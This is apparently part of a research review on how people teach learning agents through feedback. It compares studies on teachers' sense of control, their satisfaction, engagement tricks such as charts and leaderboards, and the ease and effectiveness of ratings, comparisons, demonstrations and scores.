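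A simulated teacher has no sense of control, so its advantage must come from the comparisons it chose. But it chose them using the true score of every behaviour, which a real teacher doesn't have. So although the simulation is good evidence that well-chosen comparisons help the learner, it is weak evidence that people would choose them well. Neither study measures fidelity to the teacher's own values, since the researchers told the ten experts exactly which movements to prefer.

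### When the learner asks the questions

A learner can also take over the choice of examples by asking for the ones it needs. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010), 24 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon simple concepts made from two paper shapes. One concept was a "house", a pink triangle above a square. The teacher laid out two shapes and told Simon whether they made a house. Simon could then ask the teacher to swap one of the shapes, choosing an example that its remaining hypotheses about the concept would classify differently.

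Each person taught Simon in four ways:

| Mode | When Simon asked a question |
|---|---|
| No questions | Never |
| Constant questions | After every example the teacher labelled |
| Mixed initiative | When the last example had taught it nothing, or when over 80% of possible examples would teach it nothing |
| Questions on request | When the teacher asked whether it had any |

When Simon asked no questions, only six of the 24 people taught it the concept exactly. Simon learned better in all three modes where it asked questions, and Cakmak and colleagues found no significant difference between them. Some of the improvement over the silent mode could come from practice, because everyone taught without questions first. Each mode also used a different concept, and some concepts may have been easier to teach.

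The teachers' reactions differed more between modes than Simon's learning did. Constant questioning averaged 4.46 on a scale from 1, where the teacher had complete control, to 7, where Simon did. This was significantly less control for the teacher than in any other mode. Some teachers liked being questioned constantly, and one called it "really easy because I didn't have to think", while others felt bombarded. With mixed initiative, some found the timing of the questions confusing. When asked to choose, two-thirds preferred questions on request to mixed initiative.

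Teachers answered a larger share of Simon's questions under constant questioning than in the other two modes, although the researchers had expected people to answer more when they had more control. But Simon asked a higher proportion of useless questions in the more relaxed modes, and teachers were good at spotting them. Among questions that would have taught Simon something, teachers turned down a larger share under constant questioning. So taking control away from teachers may have made them less willing to answer useful questions, even though they answered a larger share overall.

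Giving teachers more control can also waste their effort. *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, by Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz, describes a nine-person pilot in which one teacher tried to follow every suggestion from the robot and taught all four concepts perfectly. This teacher still added a few examples just in case, and about 12% of the examples they gave taught the robot nothing. Another teacher wanted to "disobey" the robot because its questions seemed inefficient. The two people whose robot never asked anything wished they could find out what it didn't understand. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that teachers can dislike having too much control as well as too little.

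Questions can also bring out preferences that people would not have volunteered. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, had 12 people create tools for learning, writing and planning with an AI system that marked undecided parts of the design and invited changes. People acted on 42% of the 330 marks. They said that 63% of the preferences they rated had emerged only when they saw the mark. In conversation, people mentioned eleven other preferences that they had never expressed to the system, in one case because the person was "too lazy to edit that". The suggestions themselves may have shaped some of the new preferences, but a system that waited for people to speak up would have missed many of them.

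A developer could give teachers a button that is always available and also prompt them occasionally at random moments. The button would let teachers report a problem when they notice it, and the prompts would show whether their silence at other times meant approval. Coroiu and colleagues tested the two methods only separately.

### Less control and less effort

Answering an AI's questions can make people feel less in control and still make a task easier. In *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 12 people in Japan replied to formal emails in three ways. They wrote some replies unaided. For others, they gave instructions to the language model GPT-4o, which drafted the reply. For the rest, GPT-4o turned the incoming email into multiple-choice questions and drafted a reply from their answers. People could skip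 questions, add their own answers and edit any draft.

When people answered questions, they felt less like the author of the reply and less in control of its content than with either of the other methods. But they reported the lowest workload and the highest satisfaction. They also worked most efficiently, although the researchers measured efficiency as characters of finished text per second, which favours long drafts. The satisfaction score came from two questions, about whether the reply was good and whether the person had finished it efficiently, so it is a poor measure of whether they enjoyed the process.

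Eighteen other people then rated the replies on seven-point scales:

| Average rating | No AI | Written instructions | AI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 4.39 | 5.65 | 5.49 |
| Readability | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.78 |
| Meeting the sender's demands | 5.19 | 5.68 | 5.88 |

Raters judged the replies significantly better overall with the AI's questions than without AI, and about as good as with written instructions. But the raters were judging how well each reply served its recipient. The participants were acting out scenarios with details supplied by the researchers, who did not measure whether the replies said what the participants themselves would have wanted to say.

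Miura and colleagues then analysed how eight people used the system for their real email over five days. Three felt less in control. One of them compared the process to "an assembly line", and another ended up sending expressions they wouldn't normally use. The five who noticed no loss of control gave reasons such as checking the drafts carefully or replacing words that didn't sound like them.

All eight could change every word before sending, so those three had full control over the result even though they didn't feel in control. The feeling seems to have depended on how much of the work people did themselves. If the same is true of teachers, a feedback format could make them feel more in control just by making them do more, even if the extra work gives the learner no new information. The email study can't show whether this happens, because no model was learning from the answers.

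### Controls that do nothing

The clearest evidence that people can feel in control when they aren't comes from fake controls. In *The Illusion of Control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018), people browsed a social-media feed with or without settings for adjusting it. They were more satisfied when they had settings, even when a slider that was supposed to change the popularity of the posts only shuffled them. When the feed didn't match what they had asked for, they often blamed themselves.

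A larger study found a much weaker effect. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 American adults a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake slider or no slider. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and a follow-up with 123 Twitter users found the same small effect.

Hsu and colleagues tested four explanations. People might expect the slider to improve the feed and then see what they expect. They might enjoy clicking, or like having a control even if they never use it. Or a shuffled feed might really be more interesting. Satisfaction rose only among people who used the slider, which fits the first explanation and none of the others. This isn't conclusive, because people chose whether to use the slider, and those who did may have been easier to please.

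Expectations can affect people's ratings even when there is no control to use. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles after reading a description of an AI system that would supposedly help them. They rated their own performance more highly when they were told to expect help, although there was no such AI.

Working controls can also increase the feeling of control. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built controls that let people adjust their feed on the social network Bluesky as they browsed, and their user study suggests that people's sense of agency increased. But a developer can't reliably tell from this feeling whether a control works. Suppose that half of all sliders are fake, and that 80% of people feel in control with a working slider and 70% with a fake one. If someone feels in control, the probability that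 their slider works is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%, only slightly higher than the 50% for all sliders.

Even when the control works, feeling in control is weak evidence of fidelity, because the feeling is about the process of teaching and fidelity depends on what the learner ends up doing. The careful teacher who unknowingly favours long answers could choose every comparison, feel entirely in charge, and still train a model to be long-winded. A teacher who blames themselves for the model's mistakes may also never report that their feedback isn't working, so the developer would lose a useful warning.

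A blind test would be more informative than asking teachers how much control they felt. The developer could train one version of a model with a teacher's feedback and another without it, then show the teacher new answers from both in random order, without labels. If the teacher doesn't prefer the version trained on their own feedback, their sense of control was misplaced.

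## Does a satisfied teacher teach better?

Krening and Feigh (2019), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, argue that developers of agents that learn from ordinary people should make teaching pleasant, because people stop teaching when they dislike it. Developers often tested such agents with simulated teachers, called oracles. An oracle never gets frustrated, so a method can pass these tests and still frustrate the people who use it. They want developers to design for the teacher's experience from the start, then test the method on people as well as oracles, measuring the teacher's frustration as well as the agent's score.

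A pleasant method helps keep teachers from quitting, but the people who stay may or may not give better feedback. Their feedback quality matters more as a question for paid annotators, who may keep doing work they dislike.

### Advice compared with praise and criticism

Krening and Feigh asked 24 people, aged 18 to 62, to train two agents by voice in a simple rescue game. Each agent had to find an injured person and take him to the exit while avoiding a radiation leak. Half of the participants started with one agent and half with the other.

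One agent learned from critique. People watched it move and made remarks such as "That's great" or "That is a bad idea". Software classified each remark as positive or negative, and an algorithm called Policy Shaping used the result as evidence about whether the agent's last move was good.

The other agent learned from advice, which people gave by saying "up", "down", "left" or "right". Its algorithm, Newtonian Action Advice, treats each instruction like a push. The agent immediately moves in that direction for a set number of steps, then makes its own choices again. It also remembers the instruction for each square it crossed and follows it there in future, unless the teacher gives a new one. Where it has no advice, it learns by trial and error from the game's score, using the same basic algorithm as the critique agent.

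People trained each agent until it behaved as they intended or they wanted to stop, then rated the experience on scales from 0 to 10. They found the advice agent significantly less frustrating (p = 0.0046), clearer in how it used their input, quicker to respond, more intelligent and better at the task. It also earned more reward and took less time to train.

The number of inputs people gave did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.26), and Krening and Feigh conclude that both took equal effort. But a non-significant difference among 24 people is weak evidence of equality. Equal numbers of inputs can also carry different amounts of information. Choosing one of four directions can convey two bits, while "good" or "bad" conveys at most one. An instruction can also steer several moves, whereas a criticism judges a move the agent has already made.

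The experiment therefore can't show that satisfaction caused the better learning, because the agents also differed in feedback format, the algorithm that used the feedback, how quickly they visibly responded and their speech software. The critique agent relied on a program that had learned to recognise positive and negative language from film reviews, and any errors the program made would have both annoyed the teacher and corrupted the feedback.

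Tests with an oracle, which feels no satisfaction, suggest that the advice agent didn't need a satisfied teacher to outperform the critique agent. The oracle drew on the same knowledge to teach both, yet the advice agent learned faster when it received input 20% of the time than the critique agent did when it received input 98% of the time. Satisfaction might still have widened the gap with human teachers.

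The training times also complicate the claim that people abandon agents they dislike. People found the critique agent more frustrating but spent longer training it, probably because it took longer to learn. The published times don't distinguish people who gave up from people who finished, and a single session can't show whether anyone would have come back the next day.

### What frustrated the teachers

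*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, a set of 2018 slides by Feigh and Krening, includes the participants' own explanations. One person "felt powerless to direct future actions" because critique couldn't stop the agent from jumping into the radioactive pit. Another didn't understand how the agent would use the critique, and a third wanted to give more complex instructions. The slides also list slow responses as a cause of frustration. Participants didn't mention the agent's reward or the training time.

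A follow-up with 24 people new to machine learning separated some of these causes. Each person trained four agents that used the same basic learning algorithm and took spoken directions. The standard agent followed each instruction for five steps. Of the other three, one followed it for only one step, one waited two seconds before obeying, and one obeyed only some of the time.

People found the standard agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most. The standard agent also earned more reward, in less time and with less advice, than the delayed or unreliable agents. Feigh and Krening conclude that people perform worse with the agent they like least.

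This is better evidence than the first experiment, because the format stayed the same. But delay and disobedience can harm learning even if the teacher stays calm. An instruction that takes effect two seconds late may no longer suit the agent's position, and an agent that ignores an instruction gets no benefit from it. Either fault would frustrate the teacher and lower the score, without the frustration causing the lower score.

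### Obedience can lower the score

The agent's score isn't always a good measure of how well someone has taught it. Krening and Feigh showed this by simulating two routes through the rescue game:

| Route | Instructions needed | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, next to the radiation | 2 | 10 | 102 |
| Longer path, away from the radiation | 4 | 12 | 100 |

Suppose a teacher wants the agent to keep well away from the radiation. An agent that obeys scores 100, two points below the best possible score, but has higher fidelity because it does what the teacher values. An agent that treated the advice only as a way to learn faster might take the longer route at first and later switch to the shorter one, which would raise its score but make the teacher feel ignored.

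This demonstration involved no people, so it doesn't show which route real teachers prefer. In the experiment with people, participants rated the advice agent as better at completing the task as they intended (p = 0.035). That is the study's closest measure of fidelity, but it may partly reflect how much more they liked the agent. People who enjoy working with an agent may rate its results generously, much as users who like a chatbot's answers may overlook their errors.

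An obedient agent also repeats the teacher's mistakes. If a teacher forgets about the radiation and asks for the shortest path, the agent keeps taking a risk the teacher would reject on reflection. Even sensible advice can hurt performance when the agent applies it too widely. In one simulation, an oracle gave advice 20% of the time, and the agent followed each instruction for five steps. It learned quickly at first, but it kept walking into walls and ended up worse than an agent that followed each instruction for one step. Krening and Feigh point out that a person would have noticed and corrected this. A method that stores advice therefore depends on teachers who keep watching the agent and correcting it.

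### When the teacher can't see everything

In the rescue game, people could see the whole map and usually knew the best route. Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues repeated the comparison of the four versions in Minecraft mazes where walls hid part of the route (*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, 2021). Twenty-four people used the arrow keys to guide agents through a maze without hazards, and 30 did the same in a maze where falling into water ended the attempt.

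Afterwards, people ranked the agents and explained their rankings in their own words. The researchers counted how many people mentioned each feature as a source of frustration:

| Feature | Maze without hazards | Maze with water |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent followed advice | 67% | 50% |
| How quickly it responded | 33% | 47% |
| Random behaviour | 33% | 27% |
| How clear its behaviour was | 33% | 23% |
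| Whether it improved | 0% | 7% |

Hardly anyone mentioned improvement. This is evidence against the idea that teachers are pleased mainly by an agent getting better at the task, though people may not always know why they feel frustrated. Improvement came up somewhat more often when people explained which agents seemed intelligent. So teachers may judge an agent's ability partly by its progress, but the experience of teaching it by whether it responds to their feedback.

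The least reliable agent, which followed advice only 60% of the time, was the most frustrating. In the maze without hazards, people gave the other three agents less advice when they met them in the second half of the session, which Srivastava and colleagues attribute to fatigue or loss of interest. Advice to the unreliable agent didn't fall in the same way, and people seem to have stayed attentive because it kept needing correction. The amount of feedback would therefore have been a poor measure of satisfaction here.

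Hiding part of the maze also changed how people felt about delay. When they could see the whole map, the two-second wait was the most frustrating feature, but in the maze with water, the delayed agent was the least frustrating. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the pause gave people time to decide what to do next. But an otherwise identical agent without the wait, which obeyed at once for a single step, earned more reward. The two agents' ratings were close, so the result is modest, but it shows that the agent teachers find least frustrating isn't always the one that learns best.

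### Better feedback without more contentment

People can also give better feedback without reporting a better experience. For *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues asked 20 university students to teach a simulated car to climb a hill. The car lacks the power to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The researchers explained this solution to all the students beforehand.

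Ten students gave advice by pressing a key for left or right. The other ten gave evaluations, pressing a key to approve or disapprove of the car's last action. They had about half a second to respond at each step and could stay silent. Each person taught for one attempt and could stop when they thought the car had learned or when they got tired.

Students who gave advice did so on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.037), which Bignold and colleagues interpret as a willingness to help for longer. Their feedback was also nearly twice as accurate, a difference far too large to put down to chance. They responded on almost twice the share of available steps, but this result was weaker (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues count it as significant only because they set the threshold at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their results, instead of the usual 0.05.

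Despite these differences, the two groups were about equally satisfied with the time they spent. The question was only about time, so one group could still have enjoyed the work more. But nothing suggests that greater satisfaction made the advice more accurate.

Response delay is a more likely explanation. The best action for the car usually stays the same for many steps, so "right" is probably still correct if it arrives one step late. But a late "yes" applies to whatever the car has just done. If an untrained car chooses among its three actions at random and only one is best, a late "yes" will praise the best action only a third of the time. Evaluators may have judged the car correctly and still produced bad data. A longer response window, or software that matched each evaluation to the action the person had in mind, might remove much of advice's advantage even if evaluators were no happier.

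### Encouraging people to teach more

If pleasant teaching keeps people involved, developers might try to increase their involvement directly. Researchers tried this in several experiments with TAMER, a method in which an agent fits a reward model to a person's positive and negative feedback, then takes the action with the highest predicted reward. People taught the agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones.

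In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, reported an experiment with 51 people who could train an agent as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of its uncertainty about each move. The percentages compare each chart with the plain game:

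| What people saw | Extra training time | Extra feedback | Final lines cleared per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | | | 926.5 |
| Performance chart | 220% | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty chart | 128% | 390% | 645.1 |

Both charts clearly increased the amount of feedback. Their effects on the agents' final performance are much less certain, because neither differed significantly from the plain game (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart). Extra feedback doesn't seem to have reliably produced better agents, and the group that gave by far the most feedback had the lowest average score.

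Li and colleagues explain the pattern with the saying "you get what you measure". People who saw performance tried to raise it, and people who saw uncertainty tried to reduce it. The uncertainty chart was easy to satisfy because of how the researchers calculated it:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

Here d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the current situation to the three most similar ones that have already received feedback. If these are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 3.2. When the teacher presses either key, the current situation joins the list at distance 0. The three smallest distances are now 0, 2 and 4, and uncertainty falls to 1.2. The formula doesn't depend on whether the feedback was correct, so a careless answer lowers the bar as much as a thoughtful one.

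In a fuller analysis, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested whether careless feedback could explain the poor scores. They took the feedback from people who saw only the game and added random feedback at some moments when those people had given none. Adding it 25% of the time produced agents about as good as those in the uncertainty group. Random feedback could therefore explain the poor scores, but this doesn't prove that people gave it.

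Sympathy for the agent may also have played a part. Among people who saw the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). The researchers tested 24 such correlations in small groups, so this one may be due to chance. If it is real, one possible explanation is that teachers who care about an agent's apparent confusion try to relieve it with feedback that doesn't help.

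People can also give more feedback because something is going wrong. In a 2012 experiment on 79 students, Knox, Glass and colleagues programmed some Tetris agents to play worse whenever their teacher gave feedback less often (*How humans teach agents*). A second group of agents played just as badly at times, but not in response to their own teacher. A third group always chose the move they expected the teacher to like most.

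Across all the students, the amount of feedback didn't differ significantly between the groups. Among the 36 left after Knox and colleagues excluded poor trainers and the people paired with them, the agents that misbehaved in response to silence received more feedback, though the evidence was borderline (p < 0.1). In the full sample, the agents that always tried their best learned significantly better than the other two groups. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves may not help much in choosing between good ones, or that frustration may have made the teachers less careful.

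To separate these explanations, they propose keeping the moves each agent made but replacing the students' feedback with ratings from one fixed formula. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, their moves were the cause. If the gap disappeared, the students probably gave those agents worse feedback.

A later study, *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2017), had more success. Among its 85 participants, a leaderboard comparing each person's agent with agents that others had trained increased engagement and improved the agents' performance. Sending people updates on their agent's relative performance increased both further. Like the performance chart, the leaderboard measured something the researchers wanted to improve. A leaderboard that ranked people by how often they pressed a key might have encouraged the same careless feedback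 as the uncertainty chart.

All these experiments measured engagement by time spent and feedback given, but the developer also needs to know whether someone gives a lot of feedback because they enjoy teaching, want to beat other people or can't get the agent to behave.

### Does satisfaction come before good teaching or after it?

A satisfied teacher may pay closer attention and so train a better agent. Or the agent may learn well for other reasons and please its teacher by improving. A feature such as quick obedience may also make the agent easier to teach and the teacher happier.

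The experiments fit the third explanation best. Prompt, reliable agents usually frustrated people less and learned better, but promptness and reliability would help an agent learn whatever the teacher's mood. Oracles also trained the advice agent faster than the critique agent, even though oracles feel no satisfaction. This doesn't rule out an additional effect of satisfaction, because no experiment changed people's satisfaction while holding everything else fixed.

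Researchers could test whether satisfaction improves teaching by randomly assigning people to practise with an agent that obeys promptly or one that often ignores them. Everyone would then judge the same recorded moves, and the researchers would train identical agents on each group's judgments. If the people who practised with the obedient agent judged the moves more accurately, and the agents trained on their judgments learned better, satisfaction would be a plausible cause. The researchers would still need to check that practising with the other agent hadn't tired people out or taught them different standards.

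To test whether an agent's progress makes its teacher more satisfied, researchers would need an agent whose progress didn't depend on the teacher. They could script it to improve for half of the participants and stay the same for the rest, while obeying both groups equally promptly. If people enjoyed teaching the improving agent more, its progress would be the reason. A developer who saw high satisfaction alongside good results would then have to consider that the results may have caused the satisfaction.

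## Which feedback formats do teachers find easiest, and do those teach best?

Comparisons became the default partly because Christiano and colleagues found them easier to give consistently than scores. Experiments that tested the formats side by side suggest that a thumbs up or down is usually even easier. Few researchers have measured both how easy a format is to use and how well it trains a model, so there is little evidence on whether easier formats also train better models.

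### Four formats in two tasks

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), asked 144 online workers to give feedback in four formats: demonstrations, thumbs up or down, comparisons, and marking the best part. Half worked with a simulated lunar lander that had to touch down upright between two flags. They flew it, judged a video of one landing, picked the better of two videos, or used a slider to select the best stretch of a video. The other half worked on one-word captions for photographs. They typed a caption, judged a suggested one, chose between two, or selected the parts of the photograph that best justified a caption.

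Each participant used all four formats within their task and answered five questions in each. The researchers varied the order of the formats and used the simplest useful version of each, so a comparison had only two options. Apart from the preferred order, the table lists only statistically significant differences.

| Measure | Lunar lander | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported effort | Marking highest; comparisons higher than thumbs | Marking highest |
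| Time per answer | Marking longest; comparisons longer than demonstrations and thumbs | Marking longest |
| Confidence in each answer | Demonstrations and thumbs above comparisons and marking | Demonstrations highest, then thumbs |
| Frustration | Marking highest | Marking highest |
| Preferred order | Demonstrations, comparisons, thumbs, marking | Thumbs, comparisons, demonstrations, marking |

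Marking the best part ranked last in both tasks, but the rest of the order changed. Demonstrations ranked first for the lander and third for captions, perhaps because flying a lander is a small game, unlike typing captions. People also didn't always prefer the easier format. With the lander, they preferred comparisons to thumbs even though comparisons took longer, felt harder and left them less confident.

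Demonstrations were among the easiest formats, although Koppol and colleagues had expected formats with more possible answers to feel harder. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has two possible answers, while a demonstration with four possible actions at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or more than a million. The researchers suggest that people take mental shortcuts rather than consider every possible sequence of actions.

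Demonstrations can be much more tiring when the teacher has to move a real robot. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared NASA-TLX workload scores from 12 people who answered comparisons on a screen and 12 others who corrected a robot by guiding its arm. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload averaged 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding the arm, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.205). Without the physical scale, the averages were close, at 20.1 and 22.7, so there was no clear sign that comparisons took less thought.

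Marking may also be less of a burden with text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators picked the better of two chatbot answers, with or without also marking the passages they liked and disliked. Marking increased the time per pair by only 9%, from 419 seconds to 455. The answers were long and the questions deliberately hard, so annotators already had to read closely and work out their reasons before choosing. With marking, each comparison yielded about ten training pairs instead of one, although a language model wrote the improved half of most of those pairs. But the timings don't show whether annotators found marking frustrating, which was the main complaint about it in the lander and caption tasks.

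### Why two measures of effort disagreed

Koppol and colleagues measured mental effort in two ways. During each task, participants had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink. A slow press suggests that the main task is taking up their attention. After using each format, participants also rated its mental effort on a nine-point scale.

In the caption task, people reacted fastest while marking, which they rated the most effortful format. In the lander task, they reacted more slowly while flying than while giving a thumbs up or down, but their effort ratings for the two formats didn't differ significantly.

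The researchers suggest that time may explain part of this, because a slower format gives people more chances to respond to the circle. Suppose that marking a photograph takes twenty seconds, with five of hard thought and fifteen of careful but easier clicking, while giving a thumbs up or down takes six seconds, also with five of hard thought. During marking, the circle will usually turn pink while people are clicking, so their average reaction will be quick. But they have thought just as hard as they would for a thumbs up or down and worked fourteen seconds longer, so they could reasonably call marking the greater effort.

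The lander result could have a physical explanation. People used the keyboard both to steer and to respond to the circle, so a slow response might show that their hands were busy more than that they were thinking hard. Koppol and colleagues add that other, unknown factors may affect how much effort people think they have made.

The ratings are probably the better guide for a developer who worries that annotators will quit, because they cover the whole experience. Reaction times might be more useful for predicting lapses of attention, but Koppol and colleagues didn't check whether slow reactions were associated with worse answers.

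They also didn't train a model, so their experiment can't show which format teaches best. They estimated performance from speed and confidence, neither of which measures accuracy. People were most confident in captions they had typed themselves, as you'd expect when they could choose any word. Even if the experiment had measured accuracy, five demonstrations and five thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings would give a learner very different material, and someone would have to train a model on each to find out which taught it more.

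### Good-or-bad ratings against comparisons

In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured both how easy people found each feedback format and how well it taught. Twenty people taught simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip, using clips one or two seconds long. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order.

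People found comparisons more demanding and more discouraging than ratings, and felt they had done the job better with ratings. A rating took them about 4.3 seconds and a comparison about 6.9, though part of the difference may be the time it takes to watch a second clip. Yet they liked the two formats equally, and one person preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Given equal teaching time, the running robot learned about as well from ratings as from comparisons, and the swimming robot learned as well or better from ratings. The study had seven people per task and no significance test, so this is modest evidence that using ratings doesn't make the training worse. White and colleagues also report that ratings consistently did better among the three best teachers in each task, but those teachers were picked after the fact, which makes the result hard to trust. For the backflip,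 White and colleagues watched the best robot from each format and judged the one trained on ratings closer to what they had in mind.

Ratings also let a person mark both clips as terrible, while a comparison only lets them pick the less terrible one or call it a tie. But good-or-bad ratings can't separate two good clips, so White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings and switching to comparisons for the fine detail.

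People seem to agree more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality by scoring single items or by comparing pairs. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they scored. Scorers used the five-point scale very differently, with one giving the lowest or highest score to 10% of items and another to 81%. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports higher agreement with comparisons. Its eight participants called comparisons more natural and less ambiguous, though not significantly faster.

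These participants were comparing pairwise choices with scores on a scale. Scores can be harder to give than a thumbs up or down because people have to decide what a 3 means. Some of the disagreement between scorers comes from that decision rather than from differences in taste, and software may be able to correct for it.

### A thumb or a score out of ten?

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested such a correction. They showed 90 crowd workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm reaching for a button. Half of the workers rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips repeated the first hundred.

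When workers rated the same clips twice, those who rated them good or bad gave the same answer for 76.3% of clips. Those who gave scores on an eleven-point scale repeated the exact score 25.2% of the time, came within one point 58.2% of the time, and came within two points 77.7% of the time. Allowing a two-point gap is lenient, since it counts a 4 and a 6 as agreement, but requiring an exact match is strict with eleven options. Random scores would match exactly 9% of the time and fall within two points 40% of the time, while random good-or-bad ratings would match half the time. Allowing for chance, workers seem to have been about as consistent with scores as with good-or-bad ratings, though less precise than the scale allowed.

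The average session lasted 29 minutes and 22 seconds with thumbs and 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that scoring required little extra effort. But time is only a rough guide to effort, and they didn't ask anyone how hard the work felt.

They then trained a separate robot controller on each person's feedback. Controllers trained on raw scores did slightly worse than those trained on thumbs, by 0.9 points on a scale from −50 to 14. When the researchers passed the scores through a filter called STEADY before training, the resulting controllers clearly beat those trained on thumbs, by 4.2 points.

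STEADY sorts each person's scores into praise and criticism, starting by dividing the first 20 at their average. It puts each later score in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart, and weights it by where it falls within that group. A 6 can count as criticism from someone who usually gives 8s and as praise from someone who usually gives 4s. Yu and colleagues already had these workers' scores when they designed STEADY, and they tested it on the same scores, so the gain might be smaller with new teachers.

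### The same ratings, two learners

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, let people choose their own rating scales. Eight participants rated clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They used between 4 and 12 levels. They could replay or skip a clip, and could add a level when they saw something worse than anything before.

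Participants reported a low average workload of 2.05 on the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on a scale from 1 to 7. But the researchers introduced the questionnaire partway through the study, and the first three participants never filled it in. The published averages are consistent with seven completed forms, so some of the other five participants probably filled it in once for each task. Nobody reported the workload of another feedback format, so the study shows that giving ratings was easy for a handful of people but not that it was easier than comparing.

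The learning results are more informative. Kharyal and colleagues gave the same human ratings to two algorithms, White's and a new one called R4. White's algorithm pulls the predicted scores of all clips with the same rating towards one value. R4 uses only their order. It takes one clip from each of the n rating levels, ranks them by predicted reward, and adjusts the reward model to reduce this error:

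error = (1/n) × Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose a person rates three clips 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model ranks them 1, 0 and 2. The error is (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67, and it falls to zero once the order is right. Clips with the same rating can keep different predicted scores.

The hopping robot's final average score was 1,410 under R4 and 724 under White's algorithm, and R4 also did better with the robot arm. The answers were the same under both algorithms, so the teachers' experience was identical. Researchers who test each format with only one algorithm can therefore mistake a better algorithm for a better format.

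R4 also matched or beat several comparison-based methods across six robot tasks, but the teachers were simulated. The researchers allowed equal numbers of ratings and comparisons, although a real teacher would have to watch twice as many clips to make the comparisons.

### Six formats with simulated teachers

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest ranking of feedback formats by how well they teach. It tested ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions in ten simulated tasks, mostly walking robots and driving. Software simulated all the feedback, deriving ratings, comparisons and descriptions from each task's true reward and taking demonstrations and corrections from agents that had already mastered the task.

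The two kinds of description generally trained the best agents, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the tasks, which is a good reason not to assume that comparisons are the best training signal.

The ranking doesn't account for the effort each format would take from a teacher. The simulation used 10,000 pieces of feedback in each format. At the speed of White's participants, 10,000 ratings would take about 12 hours and 10,000 comparisons about 19. To produce descriptions, software grouped similar moments of behaviour into 10,000 clusters and reported the average reward in each. Few people could score a cluster of joint angles and motor commands, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect. The format with the best results in simulation may be one of the hardest for people to use.

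In a running task, descriptions withstood added errors better than ratings or comparisons did. Moderate errors sometimes even improved agents' performance, especially with corrections, perhaps by keeping the reward model from giving too much weight to tiny differences. But these errors were random and of similar size for every format. Real teachers may make more mistakes in some formats than in others, and their mistakes may be biased in one direction.

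The ranking also depends on whether developers judge a format by the accuracy of its reward model or by the performance of the system trained with it. Reward models trained on demonstrations often matched the true reward poorly, yet in one task a humanoid robot trained with them reached almost expert level.

### Ease and learning side by side

People have tested ease and learning together in only a few pairings.

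| Options compared | Easier for teachers | Better for the learner | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good-or-bad ratings or comparisons (White and colleagues) | Ratings | About equal, or ratings | 20 |
| Thumbs or scores from 0 to 10 (Yu and colleagues) | Nearly equal time; workload not measured | Scores, but only after filtering | 90 |
| Spoken directions or praise and criticism (Krening and Feigh) | Directions | Directions | 24 |
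| Pairs or groups of clips (Kompatscher and colleagues) | Pairs | No clear difference | 10 |
| Comparisons with or without an explanation (Merker and colleagues) | With | With | 12 |

The easier format did not clearly train a worse learner in any of these pairings. That is encouraging, but the tasks were small robot or game problems with goals set by the researchers. None of the experiments trained a chatbot or tested whether the easier format captured the teacher's own values.

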